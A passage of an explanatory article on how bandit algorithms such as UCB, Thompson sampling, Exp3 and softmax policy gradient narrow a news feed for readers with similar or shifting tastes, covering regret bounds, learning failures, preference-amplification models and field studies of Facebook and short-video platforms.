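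These swings make it hard to say what a typical feed looks like after a given number of impressions, but there is a guarantee for the average. If the number of impressions T is known in advance, the standard choice of learning rate is

η = √(2 ln K / (K T))

and the expected regret is then at most √2 × √(T K ln K). For S and 10,000 impressions, η is about 0.008, a sixth of the value used above. The regret is at most 167 clicks, so at most 2,080 of the 10,000 articles are from B on average. This 21% is an upper limit and the true figure may be much lower. The limit falls as 1/√T when η is chosen for a longer run.

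### Softmax policy gradient

The last rule also gives each type a score and turns the scores into probabilities with an exponential formula, called the *softmax*. But it doesn't estimate rewards. It changes the scores in the direction that, on average, increases the expected number of clicks most steeply, which is why researchers call it a *policy gradient* method. *Small steps no more* (2025) gives the update after the algorithm shows one article:

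score of the type shown: add η × (1 − its probability) × reward

score of every other type: subtract η × its probability × reward

The paper's pseudocode does this. If S ignores an article, the reward is 0 and nothing changes. Some versions first subtract a baseline, such as the average click rate so far, from the reward. Ignored articles then count slightly against the type shown, but the average movement is the same.

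Under the softmax rule with η = 0.05, a click on A when A's share is 50% adds 0.05 to A's log-odds and raises its share to 51.2%. When A's share is 98.2%, a click on A adds only 0.0018, while a click on B subtracts 0.098 and raises B's share from 1.8% to 2.0%. Under Exp3, the same click on B would raise its share to 23%, because Exp3 divides the reward by B's small probability and the softmax rule doesn't.

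To get the average change per impression, multiply each step by how often it happens. A click on A has probability p × μ_A and adds 2η(1 − p), where p is A's probability. A click on B has probability (1 − p) × μ_B and subtracts 2ηp. The difference is

average change in the log-odds = 2η × p(1 − p) × gap

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at an even split and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1, so the average update shrinks as the feed narrows. When A makes up 98% of the feed, the average update is about a thirteenth of its size at 50%.

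If we ignore chance and add up these average steps, S's feed reaches 88% A after about 1,400 impressions and 98% after 7,800. Exp3 with the same η needed 500 and 1,000. Near the corner, A's probability is almost 1, so the log-odds grow at a rate proportional to B's share. This makes B's share fall roughly as 1/t:

B's share ≈ 1 / (2η × gap × t)

For S, that is 125/t, or about 1.2% after 10,000 impressions.

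*Small steps no more* proves that, for any constant learning rate, the feed converges with probability 1 to showing only the type with the highest average reward. The proof assumes a finite number of options, bounded rewards with fixed averages, and no two options with the same average. S's two types satisfy all of these assumptions.

The proof first rules out a feed that shows only one type from some point on. Suppose it showed only A. Each click would raise A's score by less and less, so B's probability could not fall faster than about 1/t. But probabilities that fall as 1/t add up to infinity, so B would certainly appear again. Both types therefore keep appearing. The average steps towards the better type also add up to infinity and outgrow the random fluctuations, so the log-odds grow without limit. With more than two types, the proof must also rule out a feed in which two inferior types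 keep appearing and the best one does not.

Knowing that an update rule eventually converges is little help in predicting what a reader sees within a year. In the paper's simulations, which had four options and a gap of 0.15 between the best two, all ten runs converged quickly at learning rates of 1 and 10. After a million rounds, one of the ten runs at a learning rate of 100 was still stuck near an inferior option, as were three of the ten at 1,000. Jia and Ouyang's *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) explains that a proof of convergence doesn't limit the expected regret, because rare runs can go badly for so long that they dominate the average.

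Very small learning rates are safe, but they can be very slow. An earlier result, in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), covered only learning rates below a threshold of about 0.00006 for S. At that rate, S's feed would take 1.2 million impressions to reach 88% A, or 68 years at 50 articles a day. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, notes a small error in the 2024 paper's regret result, which probably makes its guarantee somewhat weaker.

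More recent proofs allow much larger steps. *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, by Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, shows that with two options, regret grows only logarithmically if η is slightly below the gap, but can in some cases grow as a power of T if η is above it. For S, whose gap is 0.08, η = 0.05 is low enough. The paper's formula then limits the regret over 10,000 impressions to 79 clicks, which means fewer than 1,000 B articles on average. Adding up the average steps gives about 660 B articles.

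For more than two options, Jia and Ouyang prove logarithmic regret if η is at most the gap divided by twice the number of options. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) shows why extra options make the problem harder. The average step always favors the better of two options, but when there are more, the best one can fall further behind another that currently has a higher probability, because both gain probability as the bad options lose it.

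### The rules compared

The table uses S's click rates. The figures in the last column are estimates that mostly leave out random variation, except the one for Exp3 without a floor, which is an upper limit.

| Rule | Limiting share of B | Speed | Floor built in? | B's share of the first 10,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | Drops to 5% as soon as A leads for good | Yes | About 5% |
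| ε-greedy, ε falling as 1,250/t | 0 | Chance of B is 625/t | No | About 19% |
| UCB1 | 0 | Number of B articles grows as ln t | No, but the bonus always brings B back | About 12% |
| Thompson sampling | 0 | Chance of B falls roughly as 1/t | No | 1–2% |
| Exp3 with a floor, γ = 0.1, η = 0.05 | 5% | Exponential on average, down to the floor | Optional, included here | About 7% |
| Exp3 without a floor, counting losses, η chosen for T | 0 as T grows | Average share falls at least as fast as 1/√T | No | At most 21% |
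| Softmax policy gradient, η = 0.05 | 0 | Chance of B is about 125/t | No, but the steps shrink near the corner | About 7% |

The limiting share is a poor guide to what S sees in the first 200 days, at 50 articles a day. Over that period, UCB1 and ε-greedy with a falling ε show S more of B than the two rules that guarantee B a 5% share forever, even though they eventually phase B out. By a million impressions, B's overall share under UCB1 and ε-greedy with a falling ε is below 0.5%, less than under the other two rules.

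## What happens when a user likes two types almost equally

User S clicks on type A five times as often as on type B, so the better type is soon obvious. User W clicks on 5% of A articles and 4% of B articles, and chance can hide a lead that small. If W sees 500 articles of each type, which takes 20 days at 50 articles a day, B gets more clicks than A about one time in five. A's true lead for W reaches twice the standard error of the estimate only after about 6,900 impressions split evenly between the two types, or four and a half months. For S, A's lead reaches the same threshold in fewer than 140 impressions.

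Until then, the feed depends heavily on how the update rule handles a near-tie. Very different feeds can have low regret, because even an all-B feed would lose only 10 of W's 50 expected clicks per 1,000 impressions.

### UCB keeps the split close to even

Kalvit and Zeevi worked out how UCB divides n impressions between two arms when n is large. The answer depends on how the gap compares with √(ln n / n), which is about 3 percentage points at n = 10,000. If the gap is much smaller than that, each arm gets half of the impressions. If it is much larger, the better arm's share tends to 1. In between,

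share of the better arm = ½ + √(¼ − 1/(1 + √(1 + θ/ρ))²), with θ = n × gap² / ln n

The formula follows from setting the two UCB indices equal, and it holds for any exploration setting ρ above 1. For UCB1, which has ρ = 2, it gives these shares for type A:

| Impressions | User W | User S |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 58% | 88% |
| 100,000 | 71% | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 89% | 99.6% |

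After 200 days, W's feed is still almost evenly mixed, while S's is mostly A. W would need about 55 years to reach S's 200-day share of A.

These figures are approximations, because the theorem describes a limit in which the gap shrinks as n grows. Convergence is also very slow, because the random deviations shrink roughly like √(ln ln n / ln n), which falls only from 0.49 at 10,000 impressions to 0.44 at a million. For W, the deviations are probably modest because clicks are rare and their variance is low. By a rough calculation, about two-thirds of readers with W's tastes would get 55% to 61% A after 10,000 impressions.

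When a user likes two types exactly equally, UCB1 is unlikely to produce a lopsided feed. A bound in *From Finite to Countable-Armed Bandits* (Kalvit and Zeevi, 2021) implies that after 10,000 impressions, the chance that either type has received more than 90% of them is at most 3.2%. With more than two tied favorites and enough exploration, UCB eventually divides the feed equally among them, so the effective number of types for a user with three equal favorites would stay at three.

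### Thompson sampling can turn luck into a lasting split

Suppose a reader clicks on every article, whatever its type. Thompson sampling is equally likely to pick either type first. If it happens to pick A, the click raises A's chance of being next to ⅔. A second A article raises it to ¾. After n₁ articles of type A and n₂ of type B, Kalvit and Zeevi show that

probability that the next article is A = (n₁ + 1) / (n₁ + n₂ + 2)

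This is the rule of a *Pólya urn*. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and after each draw, you return the ball and add another of the same color. Every sequence of n₁ reds and n₂ blues has the same probability, n₁! n₂! / (n₁ + n₂ + 1)!. Multiplying by the number of such sequences gives the probability of drawing n₁ reds and n₂ blues in any order, which is 1/(n₁ + n₂ + 1). So after ten articles, all eleven possible counts of A, from 0 to 10, are equally likely.

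A's long-run share is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across runs. It exceeds 90% in a tenth of runs and falls below 10% in another tenth, so one type makes up more than 90% of the feed in a fifth of runs, even though the reader has no preference between the two.

The early draws matter most because each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before. If 90 of the first 100 articles are of type A, the long-run share of A will typically be within about 3 percentage points of 89%.

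If the reader never clicks on anything, the pattern reverses. Each ignored article makes its type look worse, and the probability of A becomes (n₂ + 1) / (n₁ + n₂ + 2). The type that has appeared less often is more likely to come next, so the split approaches half and half.

Real click rates lie between these extremes, where Kalvit and Zeevi had simulations but no proof. They ran Thompson sampling on two identical arms 20,000 times, for 10,000 rounds each. When each arm gave a reward half the time, an arm's share of the rounds ranged from almost none to almost all, whereas under UCB1 the shares clustered around one half. As the reward rate rose from zero, the distribution of Thompson sampling's shares quickly spread out from an even split towards the uniform distribution.

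More data doesn't remove the imbalance, even though the estimated click rates approach the true ones. Yan and Zhong (2026) explain why in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*. Thompson sampling splits the feed according to the difference between the two estimates relative to their uncertainty. As data accumulate, the difference and the uncertainty shrink together, so their ratio keeps fluctuating, and the type that is ahead by luck gets more of the feed at any sample size.

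Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, proved that in a version of the algorithm that uses normal distributions, an arm's long-run share is predictable if the arm is inferior or is the only best one. If several arms tie for best, their shares stay random, with a distribution that depends only on how many arms tie. Han notes that a full characterization for 0-or-1 rewards, such as clicks, is still an open problem.

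Low click rates probably delay the random split in news feeds rather than prevent it. If a reader clicks on 5% of the articles of each type, the first click comes after about 20 articles on average, and until then the algorithm balances the feed. But after 10,000 articles, the algorithm has about 500 clicks and the Beta curves are close to normal distributions, so Han's result should be a reasonable guide.

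User W slightly prefers A, so in the long run Thompson sampling will show W mostly A. In the first few weeks, however, this preference is smaller than the noise in the data. Two readers with W's tastes could therefore have quite different feeds in their second month, and someone comparing the feeds might wrongly conclude that the readers have different interests.

### Restoring the even split

A small change to Thompson sampling makes it behave more like UCB. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (Halder, Pan and Khamaru, 2025) multiplies the variance of each arm's curve by a factor that grows slowly with the number of rounds. The wider curves make the algorithm less sensitive to small differences between the estimates. The paper proves that two tied arms then each get half of the rounds in the long run.

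The drawback is that the algorithm shows inferior arms more often. The regret bound grows by at most the inflation factor, an increase the paper describes as modest. In its simulation with 10,000 rounds, though, the factor is about 9.7. According to a long-run formula that Yan and Zhong derived, the algorithm would then show each inferior arm about seven times as often, so a reader like S would see a noticeable number of unwanted articles.

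Yan and Zhong extended the proof to any number of tied arms and showed that the factor can grow as slowly as one likes. They also analyzed an alternative that adds a bonus to each arm's estimate, larger for arms that have appeared less, and leaves the variance unchanged. In simulations with three tied arms and three inferior ones, both methods made the split more even, and regret rose moderately. Stronger inflation or larger bonuses made the split more even but lost more reward.

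The methods in these papers are designed to get reliable statistics from experiments, and none of the papers tests a news feed. The methods also don't guarantee variety, because they still phase out any type that is even slightly worse than the best.

### Getting stuck on the worse type

When a reader likes two types equally, a feed that shows mostly one of them loses no clicks. An algorithm can also settle permanently on a type the reader likes less, which researchers call a learning failure.

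The simplest case is a *greedy* algorithm, which always shows the type with the highest observed click rate and never explores. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives the classic example. The algorithm tries each of two arms once, and by chance the better arm gives a reward of 0 while the other gives 1. The other arm's average can fall but never reaches 0, so the algorithm never tries the better arm again and that arm's average stays at 0.

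Low click rates make this worse. Suppose a greedy algorithm starts both types at zero and breaks ties at random. It then shows whichever type gets the first click forever, because the other type's observed rate is still zero. For user W, the first click is on B with probability 0.04/0.09, or 44%. For user S, the probability is still 17%.

A longer trial period reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general proofs that greedy algorithms fail, including when the choices are mildly optimistic or pessimistic. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows how a greedy algorithm can get permanently stuck on a "decoy" arm. The early data must make the other arms look worse than the decoy, and the decoy's own average must then stay close to its true value. There is a positive probability that both happen.

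The main exceptions in the literature are linear contextual bandits, where the reward is a linear function of the context. Feeds use context, so a greedy feed may do better than these examples suggest.

Algorithms that choose at random can also get stuck. *Natural policy gradient* is a variant of the softmax policy gradient that makes much larger updates for unlikely options:

score of the type shown: add η × (reward − baseline) ÷ its probability

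In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied how the baseline affects concentration on a single type. If the baseline is below every possible reward, each showing of a type raises its probability, even when the reader ignores the article. They simulated two arms with fixed rewards of 1 and 0, using a baseline of −1. They did 100 runs at each of three learning rates, and 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the arm with reward 0, from the lowest learning rate to the highest.

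A designer is unlikely to choose a baseline of −1 for clicks. But a feed that uses viewing time as the reward could have a similar problem without any baseline, because users watch even a video they dislike for a second or two.

If Exp3 counts rewards and has no floor, it makes the same update with a baseline of zero. In the earlier example, user S clicked on B after B's share had fallen to 0.25%, and that one click gave B nearly the whole feed. The click leaves A with a probability below one in a million, and further clicks on B reduce it more, so the chance that A ever appears again is about 1 in 1,000. By a rough calculation, about 1 in 100 readers with S's tastes would click on B at this stage or later.

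*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure of this risk, the *committal rate*. It describes how fast the combined probability of the other arms falls if an algorithm happens to pick the same arm in every round. The rate is α if that probability falls like 1/t^α, where t is the number of rounds, and infinite if it falls exponentially.

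An algorithm is certain to reach the best arm only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse arm. The softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1, so it is bound to pick the other arms again, as in the proof for that algorithm. The natural policy gradient has an infinite rate. Its probabilities for the other arms fall exponentially and so have a finite sum, which means it may never pick those arms again.

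A low committal rate isn't enough by itself, since an algorithm that never updates has a rate of 0 and learns nothing. Mei and colleagues also assume that each arm always gives the same reward, which isn't true of clicks. Under that assumption, they prove that no algorithm in a broad class can both be certain to reach the best arm and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t.

Researchers have proved that, when one type is better, several rules from the previous section don't get stuck on a worse one: UCB with ρ above 1, standard Thompson sampling and the softmax policy gradient with a constant learning rate. ε-greedy also avoids getting stuck if ε is constant or falls as 1/t. Chung and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient reaches the best type with any bounded baseline if every type keeps a minimum probability that falls more slowly than 1/√t. A constant minimum, as in the usual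 form of Exp3, is enough.

These guarantees all concern the long run and assume that the reader's tastes are fixed. If the feed changes what the reader likes, chance results early on can have lasting effects under any of these rules.

### What the click data can hide

A reader whose feed is 90% A may like both types equally, or even prefer B, and the system's own data may not show this.

Click totals are the most misleading, because they mainly reflect what the feed showed. Click rates correct for this, but the rate for the type shown less often is based on much less data.

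Suppose W has clicked on two of the 100 A articles it was shown and 36 of the 900 B articles. The observed rates are 2% and 4%, so W seems to like B twice as much as A. But someone who clicks on 5% of A articles will click on two or fewer out of 100 about 12% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for A runs from 0.2% to 7%, which includes the true rate. Showing W more B articles would make the estimate for B more precise without correcting the one for A.

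The estimates also tend to be too low. When the algorithm overestimates a type, it shows that type more and the new data correct the estimate, but it shows an underestimated type less, so that error lasts longer. Han found this bias in simulations of Thompson sampling, where the estimated rewards of tied arms were more often too low than too high. Standard confidence intervals don't account for it. For two tied arms, Han's figures imply that a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 90% of the time.

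Random exploration avoids this bias because it shows articles regardless of how their type has done so far. But a small amount of it gives imprecise estimates. If ε-greedy settles on B for user W and shows A in 5% of 10,000 impressions, W sees 500 A articles. The standard error of A's estimated click rate is then about 1 percentage point, as large as the difference between W's two click rates.

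## How changing tastes reinforce the narrowing

So far, each reader's click rates have stayed the same whatever the feed showed. But if reading about sport makes people like sport more, the gap between their click rates for sport and for other types grows as the feed narrows to sport. User W, who clicks on 5% of type A articles and 4% of type B articles, starts with only a slight preference for type A. A few months of mostly type A could give W a strong preference, like user S's.

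Several research groups have modelled such a preference shift. In their models, it makes a narrow feed harder to reverse. However, the models assume a rule for how tastes change, and the evidence from real users is limited.

### Interest as a random walk

Jiang and colleagues describe a user's interest in an item, or in a whole category, by a number μ. In their simulation, the user clicks with probability

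φ(μ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

An interest of 0 means a click rate of 50%, an interest of 2 means 88%, and −2 means 12%. Each showing then changes the interest by a small step δ:

after a click: new μ = μ + δ

after an ignored item: new μ = μ − δ

With δ = 0.01, a user whose interest is 1 clicks 73% of the time, so the interest rises by an average of 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27) = 0.0046 per showing. An interest of −1 falls by the same amount on average. At 0 the average change is zero, and a few chance clicks can determine whether the interest goes on to rise or fall.

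The total change is the distance ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ between the current and the initial interests, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all items. Jiang and colleagues define two kinds of runaway interest:

weakly degenerate: lim sup ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞ with probability 1

strongly degenerate: lim ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞ with probability 1

In the weak case, the distance eventually exceeds any bound but may later fall back below it. In the strong case, the distance grows without limit and stays large.

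Their two theorems concern a system that shows one item forever. Let F(μ, x) be the probability that the next step is at most x when the interest is μ. Theorem 1 requires F to be continuous at x = 0 for every μ, and it requires a threshold μ° such that

F(μ, 0) < 1 for all μ ≥ μ°, and F(μ, 0) > 0 for all μ ≤ μ°

This means that the interest always has some chance of rising when it is above the threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. The interest is then weakly degenerate. To see why, take any range, such as −10 to 10. From anywhere inside it, a long enough run of steps in one direction takes the interest outside the range. Such a run may be very unlikely, but its probability never drops below a fixed minimum, and there are infinitely many chances for it to happen.

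Theorem 2 adds that no step may be larger than some limit c, and that the average step f̄(μ) must point outwards at both ends. For some ε > 0,

f̄(μ) > ε for all sufficiently high μ, and f̄(μ) < −ε for all sufficiently low μ

The interest then goes to +∞ or −∞ with probability 1. Far from the middle, the average step outweighs the noise, so an interest that gets far enough out has a better than even chance of never returning. If it does return, Theorem 1 guarantees that it will leave again, and eventually it leaves permanently.

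Theorem 1 is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't require reinforcement. Suppose people get bored, so each click lowers the interest by 0.01 and each ignored item raises it by 0.01. The conditions of Theorem 1 still hold, but the average step is always towards zero. By a rough calculation, it would take more than 10²⁰ showings for the interest to get from 0 to 1. Only Theorem 2 describes tastes that move far from zero and stay there, because it assumes the outward push.

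Equal steps also don't suit news feeds, where people ignore most articles. User S ignores nine out of ten type A articles, so with equal steps S's click rate for A would drop from 10% to about 4.5% after 100 of them. But the theorems also allow unequal steps. If a click added 0.019 and an ignored article subtracted 0.001, the interest would rise on average whenever the click rate was above 5%. S's click rate for A would then double to 20% after about 470 type A articles, while the rate for B would slowly fall from 2%. User W's click rate for A is exactly 5%, so whether W's interest in A rose or fell would depend on chance.

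### Five recommenders and a hundred items

Jiang and colleagues simulated a user and a pool of 100 items. The system showed five items at each of 5,000 steps. Initial interests lay between −1 and 1, corresponding to click rates between 27% and 73%. Each item had its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. The results are averages over 30 runs.

The table lists the five recommenders by how fast interests changed, from fastest to slowest. The last column comes from a separate simulation in which new items kept arriving.

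| Recommender | Which five items it shows | Growth of the pool that stopped the degeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Those with the largest δ | None of the rates tested |
| Oracle | Those with the highest true interest | None of the rates tested |
| Thompson sampling | Those with the highest random draws | In proportion to time |
| UCB | Items it has never shown, then those with the highest index | In proportion to the square root of time |
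| Random | Any five | In proportion to the square root of time |

Under every recommender except Random, both the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items. Random showed each item about 250 times, which avoided a filter bubble, but the user's interests still drifted into an echo chamber, though much more slowly.

A narrow feed isn't in itself a sign of changing tastes, because the Oracle would show the same five items forever even if interests were fixed. Reinforcement widens the lead of those five items over time, so other items become less and less likely to replace them.

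About half of the items had a negative δ, so clicking on them lowered the user's interest. For these items, the average step points back towards zero and Theorem 2 doesn't apply, although Jiang and colleagues write that interest diverges for every item. The Optimal Oracle picks items by δ alone, so it keeps showing an item that the user mildly disliked at the start, and the dislike deepens.

Adding random error to the Oracle's ranking made interests change faster. Suppose item X has an interest of 1 and a δ of 0.001, while item Y has an interest of 0.5 and a δ of 0.01. An Oracle with one slot would always show X, whose interest hardly grows. With enough noise, it would show both about equally often, and after roughly 160 showings of each, Y would overtake X and the gap would keep growing. Noise helps the system find the items for which the user's interest is easiest to change. Beyond a certain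 level, more noise spread the showings over more items and slowed the change.

A growing pool works by limiting how often any one item can appear. The system has to show at least one item infinitely often if the pool is finite, but it can avoid this if the pool keeps growing. It can keep every item below a fixed number of showings only if new items arrive at least in proportion to time. UCB benefits most because it shows every new item at least once before returning to old ones.

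News sites publish new articles every day, but these help counter the narrowing only if the reader is interested in individual articles. If the reader is interested in a type of content, such as sport, the pool is a handful of types, and new articles don't enlarge it.

### Preference amplification at Facebook

The model treats every item as independent, so clicking on one football article has no effect on the user's interest in the next one. Researchers at Harvard and Facebook criticized this, because real recommenders use reactions to one item to predict reactions to similar ones. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, instead study *matrix factorization*, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. The numbers might stand for genre or length, for example. An item's score is

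s = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …

where u is the user's list and x is the item's. The system predicts that the user will like the item with probability φ(s), the same curve as before.

The system then draws the next item with probability proportional to e^(βs), where s is the item's score and β controls how random the choice is. If two items have scores of 1 and 0, the first gets 62% of the showings at β = 0.5 and 88% at β = 2. As β grows, the system gets closer to always showing the item with the highest score.

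The simulated user differs slightly from the prediction:

true probability of liking the item = φ(s) + γ × α × r(s), with r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user is influenced. The factor α keeps the result between 0 and 1. It equals 1 − φ(s) for positive scores and φ(s) for negative ones. A user likes items with positive scores more than the system predicts, and items with negative scores less.

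With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.5, for instance, the system predicts 62%, but the true figure is 79%. The system raises the score to correct its error. At a score of 0.7 it predicts 67%, but the true figure has risen to 83%.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove when this chase goes on forever:

- If the items vary along every feature (the matrix XXᵀ built from their features has full rank), the system and the user are in equilibrium only when all of the user's numbers are zero.
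- From any other starting point, the length of the user's list grows with every average update.
- If the features are also uncorrelated and on the same scale (XXᵀ is the identity matrix), every nonzero score moves further from zero and keeps its sign.

Mild likes and dislikes then become strong ones. The proofs don't establish how fast this happens, but because r(s) shrinks quickly for large scores, the changes become very slow once the user has a firm opinion.

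In simulations, a higher β made the feed concentrate faster on items that matched the user's initial profile. It made the user's list grow more slowly when the items were synthetic, but faster with real film and song ratings. Narrower exposure therefore didn't always come with stronger tastes, even though the model was built to link them.

Even when a type made up only 0.1% of the items, users who were initially inclined towards it saw more and more of it, with similar but more common items acting as a "bridge". According to *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, Facebook's summary for a general audience (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), even a slight preference for a category can lead to ever higher concentrations of it.

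This result depends on the unusual assumption that the user's true taste can be computed from the system's current score. If an engineer lowered the score for sport by hand, the simulated user would immediately like sport less. With real people, the system's estimate of their tastes can be badly wrong, and the model does not allow for this.

Kalimeris and colleagues also report an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users who, over a week, had seen an average of more than 25% videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow. For three weeks, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for half of these users, with 37,000 people in each group. The treated group saw progressively less of this content than the control group, and its likes, comments and other interactions with videos overall rose by up to 2%.

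One would expect less exposure after cutting the scores to a tenth. The growing difference fits a feedback loop, since fewer showings also mean fewer clicks for the system to learn from. But the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's tastes had changed. The rise in interactions is slightly hard to reconcile with preference amplification, because people who had grown to like these videos more should have interacted less when shown fewer of them. The rise fits better with a recommender that had overestimated how much of this content people wanted.

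### When the feed can create the preference

If tastes follow the feed, a recommender doesn't need to find out what the user likes best. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent the user's preferences and each item as arrows of length 1, p and q. The affinity p·q is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After each recommendation,

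new p = p + η × (p·q) × q, rescaled to length 1

A user's preferences move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. If the system keeps showing the same item, the preferences converge to that item when the initial affinity is positive and to its exact opposite when it is negative. With η = 0.1 and an initial affinity of 0.1, the affinity reaches 0.74 after 25 showings and 0.996 after 50.

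When tastes change with exposure, a system that maximizes affinity can pick any item the user likes even slightly and show it forever, and its total regret stays below a constant. It only needs to explore enough to learn whether the user's initial reaction to an item is positive or negative. With fixed tastes, regret grows at least with the logarithm of time, according to the Lai–Robbins bound.

Users who start with different tastes but get the same nearest item all end up with tastes aligned with that item. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse" and distinguish it from polarization, in which a whole population moves to two opposite poles. Earlier research with the same update rule found that polarization can happen without personalization, even when everyone sees identical content.

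Dean and Morgenstern also ask how a recommender could avoid changing a user's preferences. Always showing the item closest to the initial preferences fails, because the preferences drift until they match that item. A random mix can work, since items on different sides of the user's preferences pull them in different directions. Dean and Morgenstern show how to choose the proportions so that these pulls cancel out at the initial preferences. This requires a varied enough set of items, knowledge of the initial preferences and a user whose sensitivity declines over time. Under those conditions, a mix is the best feed for keeping preferences stable, though high ratings don't require one.

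### A site that attracts its own audience

A news site can also narrow without changing anyone's mind, if its slant affects who visits. Shah, Blanchet and Johari, in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, give the example of a site whose liberal articles attract more liberal readers. In their model, each visitor comes once, and the site doesn't know what the visitor likes. The probability that the next visitor likes type a is proportional to

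(past clicks on type a + initial popularity of a)^α

where α measures how strongly success attracts similar people. Suppose the site has liberal and conservative articles, each with an initial popularity of 1, and has received nine clicks on liberal articles and none on conservative ones. The chance that the next visitor likes liberal articles is then 76% for α = 0.5, 91% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 2.

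UCB can get stuck on the worse type when tastes change, though it never does when tastes are fixed. If the first few visitors who see the better type happen not to like it, UCB shows it less, and fewer people who would like it arrive. Shah and colleagues prove that for every α above zero, the better type has a positive probability of never getting a click.

One proposed algorithm keeps the audience balanced until it is confident which type is better. It then switches to that type and the audience follows, so the site still ends up with one type of content. For α = 1, the algorithm's regret grows roughly as the square of ln T, instead of ln T as in the standard problem, because readers whom the weaker type attracted during the trial period keep coming.

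In this pattern, the whole platform tilts. The site's totals look the same as they would under a preference shift, because the click rate for liberal articles rises in both cases. Telling the two apart requires following the same people over time.

### Do tastes move this way?

The models in which people's tastes change are all built on the premise that people grow to like content more if they already like it and less if they dislike it. Psychologists have found that tastes can also change in other ways.

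| Assumption | After repeated showings of a type the user likes | After repeated showings of a type the user dislikes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement (Jiang, Kalimeris, Dean and Morgenstern) | Interest rises | Interest falls |
| Mere exposure | Interest rises | Interest rises |
| Boredom | Interest falls | Interest falls |

*Mere exposure* is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) notes that much of the research on it used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who don't know Japanese. Studies of advertising and audiovisual content are more relevant to feeds. The paper cites an average increase of 0.2 points on a 7-point scale for each additional exposure, but only 0.03 when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. If mere exposure dominates, showing B to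 user S would make S like B more and narrow the gap.

Boredom also works against reinforcement. In the satiation model of Leqi and colleagues, repetition lowers rewards, though they mention that brand loyalty, in which repetition raises rewards, is also worth modelling.

*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a model by Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto in which enjoyment of a style first rises with exposure and then falls. A recommender that treats familiarity as a sign of quality eventually stops exploring and shows the same favorites until the user is bored. In the simulations, moderate prediction errors improved long-term satisfaction because they introduced new styles and gave users a break from old ones. The model uses no data from real listeners. Such data would be hard to collect because, as Knight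 points out, platforms' experiments usually run for weeks or months, while tastes in music develop over years.

### Measurements in real users

A feed can narrow even when the user's tastes don't change. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran bots whose preset interests stayed fixed, and the feed typically amplified content matching those interests within the first 200 videos.

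Click and rating records have the same problem. Earlier researchers had found that the films MovieLens recommended to users and the films those users rated both became less varied over time. Jiang and colleagues applied their own models to these data, but the results were inconclusive and depended on what they used as a stand-in for interest.

The best large experiment from 2026 points towards learning by the algorithm. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang) studied a short-video platform's attempt to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted clips of celebrities reminding viewers to sleep for a randomly chosen group of users. The boost affected at most one in 400 of the videos they saw. Their late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and was still 3.6% above the control group's eight weeks later. The feed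 also shifted slightly towards related categories such as games, which rose from 3.92% to about 4.07% of recommendations.

To separate the feed from the users, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two factors:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that users played

The second factor rose in almost all of the 38 categories, with no clear link to how closely they were related to celebrity content (p = 0.23). If the clips had given people a taste for celebrity content, it should have risen most in related categories. The first factor was closely linked to how related a category was (p < 0.001). Luo and colleagues conclude that the algorithm mainly discovered tastes that users already had. Before the campaign, it had rarely shown some users this content and so had little chance to learn that they liked it, much like a greedy algorithm that stops showing a type too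 early.

The split doesn't measure taste alone, because the algorithm also chooses which videos to show within each category, and better choices raise the share that people play. Stronger attachment to the platform as a whole would raise that share too. Luo and colleagues can't fully rule out stronger attachment, but they found no change in live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender doesn't control.

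In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) analyzed donated TikTok histories covering up to 160 days and sorted the videos into 100 clusters by content. On a typical day, people spent about half of their viewing time on their top five clusters, and this share showed no upward trend. About four of the top five were different the next day. If each day's viewing strongly reinforced the same interests, the leading clusters should have lasted longer and taken up more time. This analysis could miss slow changes in broader interests, since a football fan might move between several sports clusters from day to day. Some users may also have settled into their tastes before the records began.

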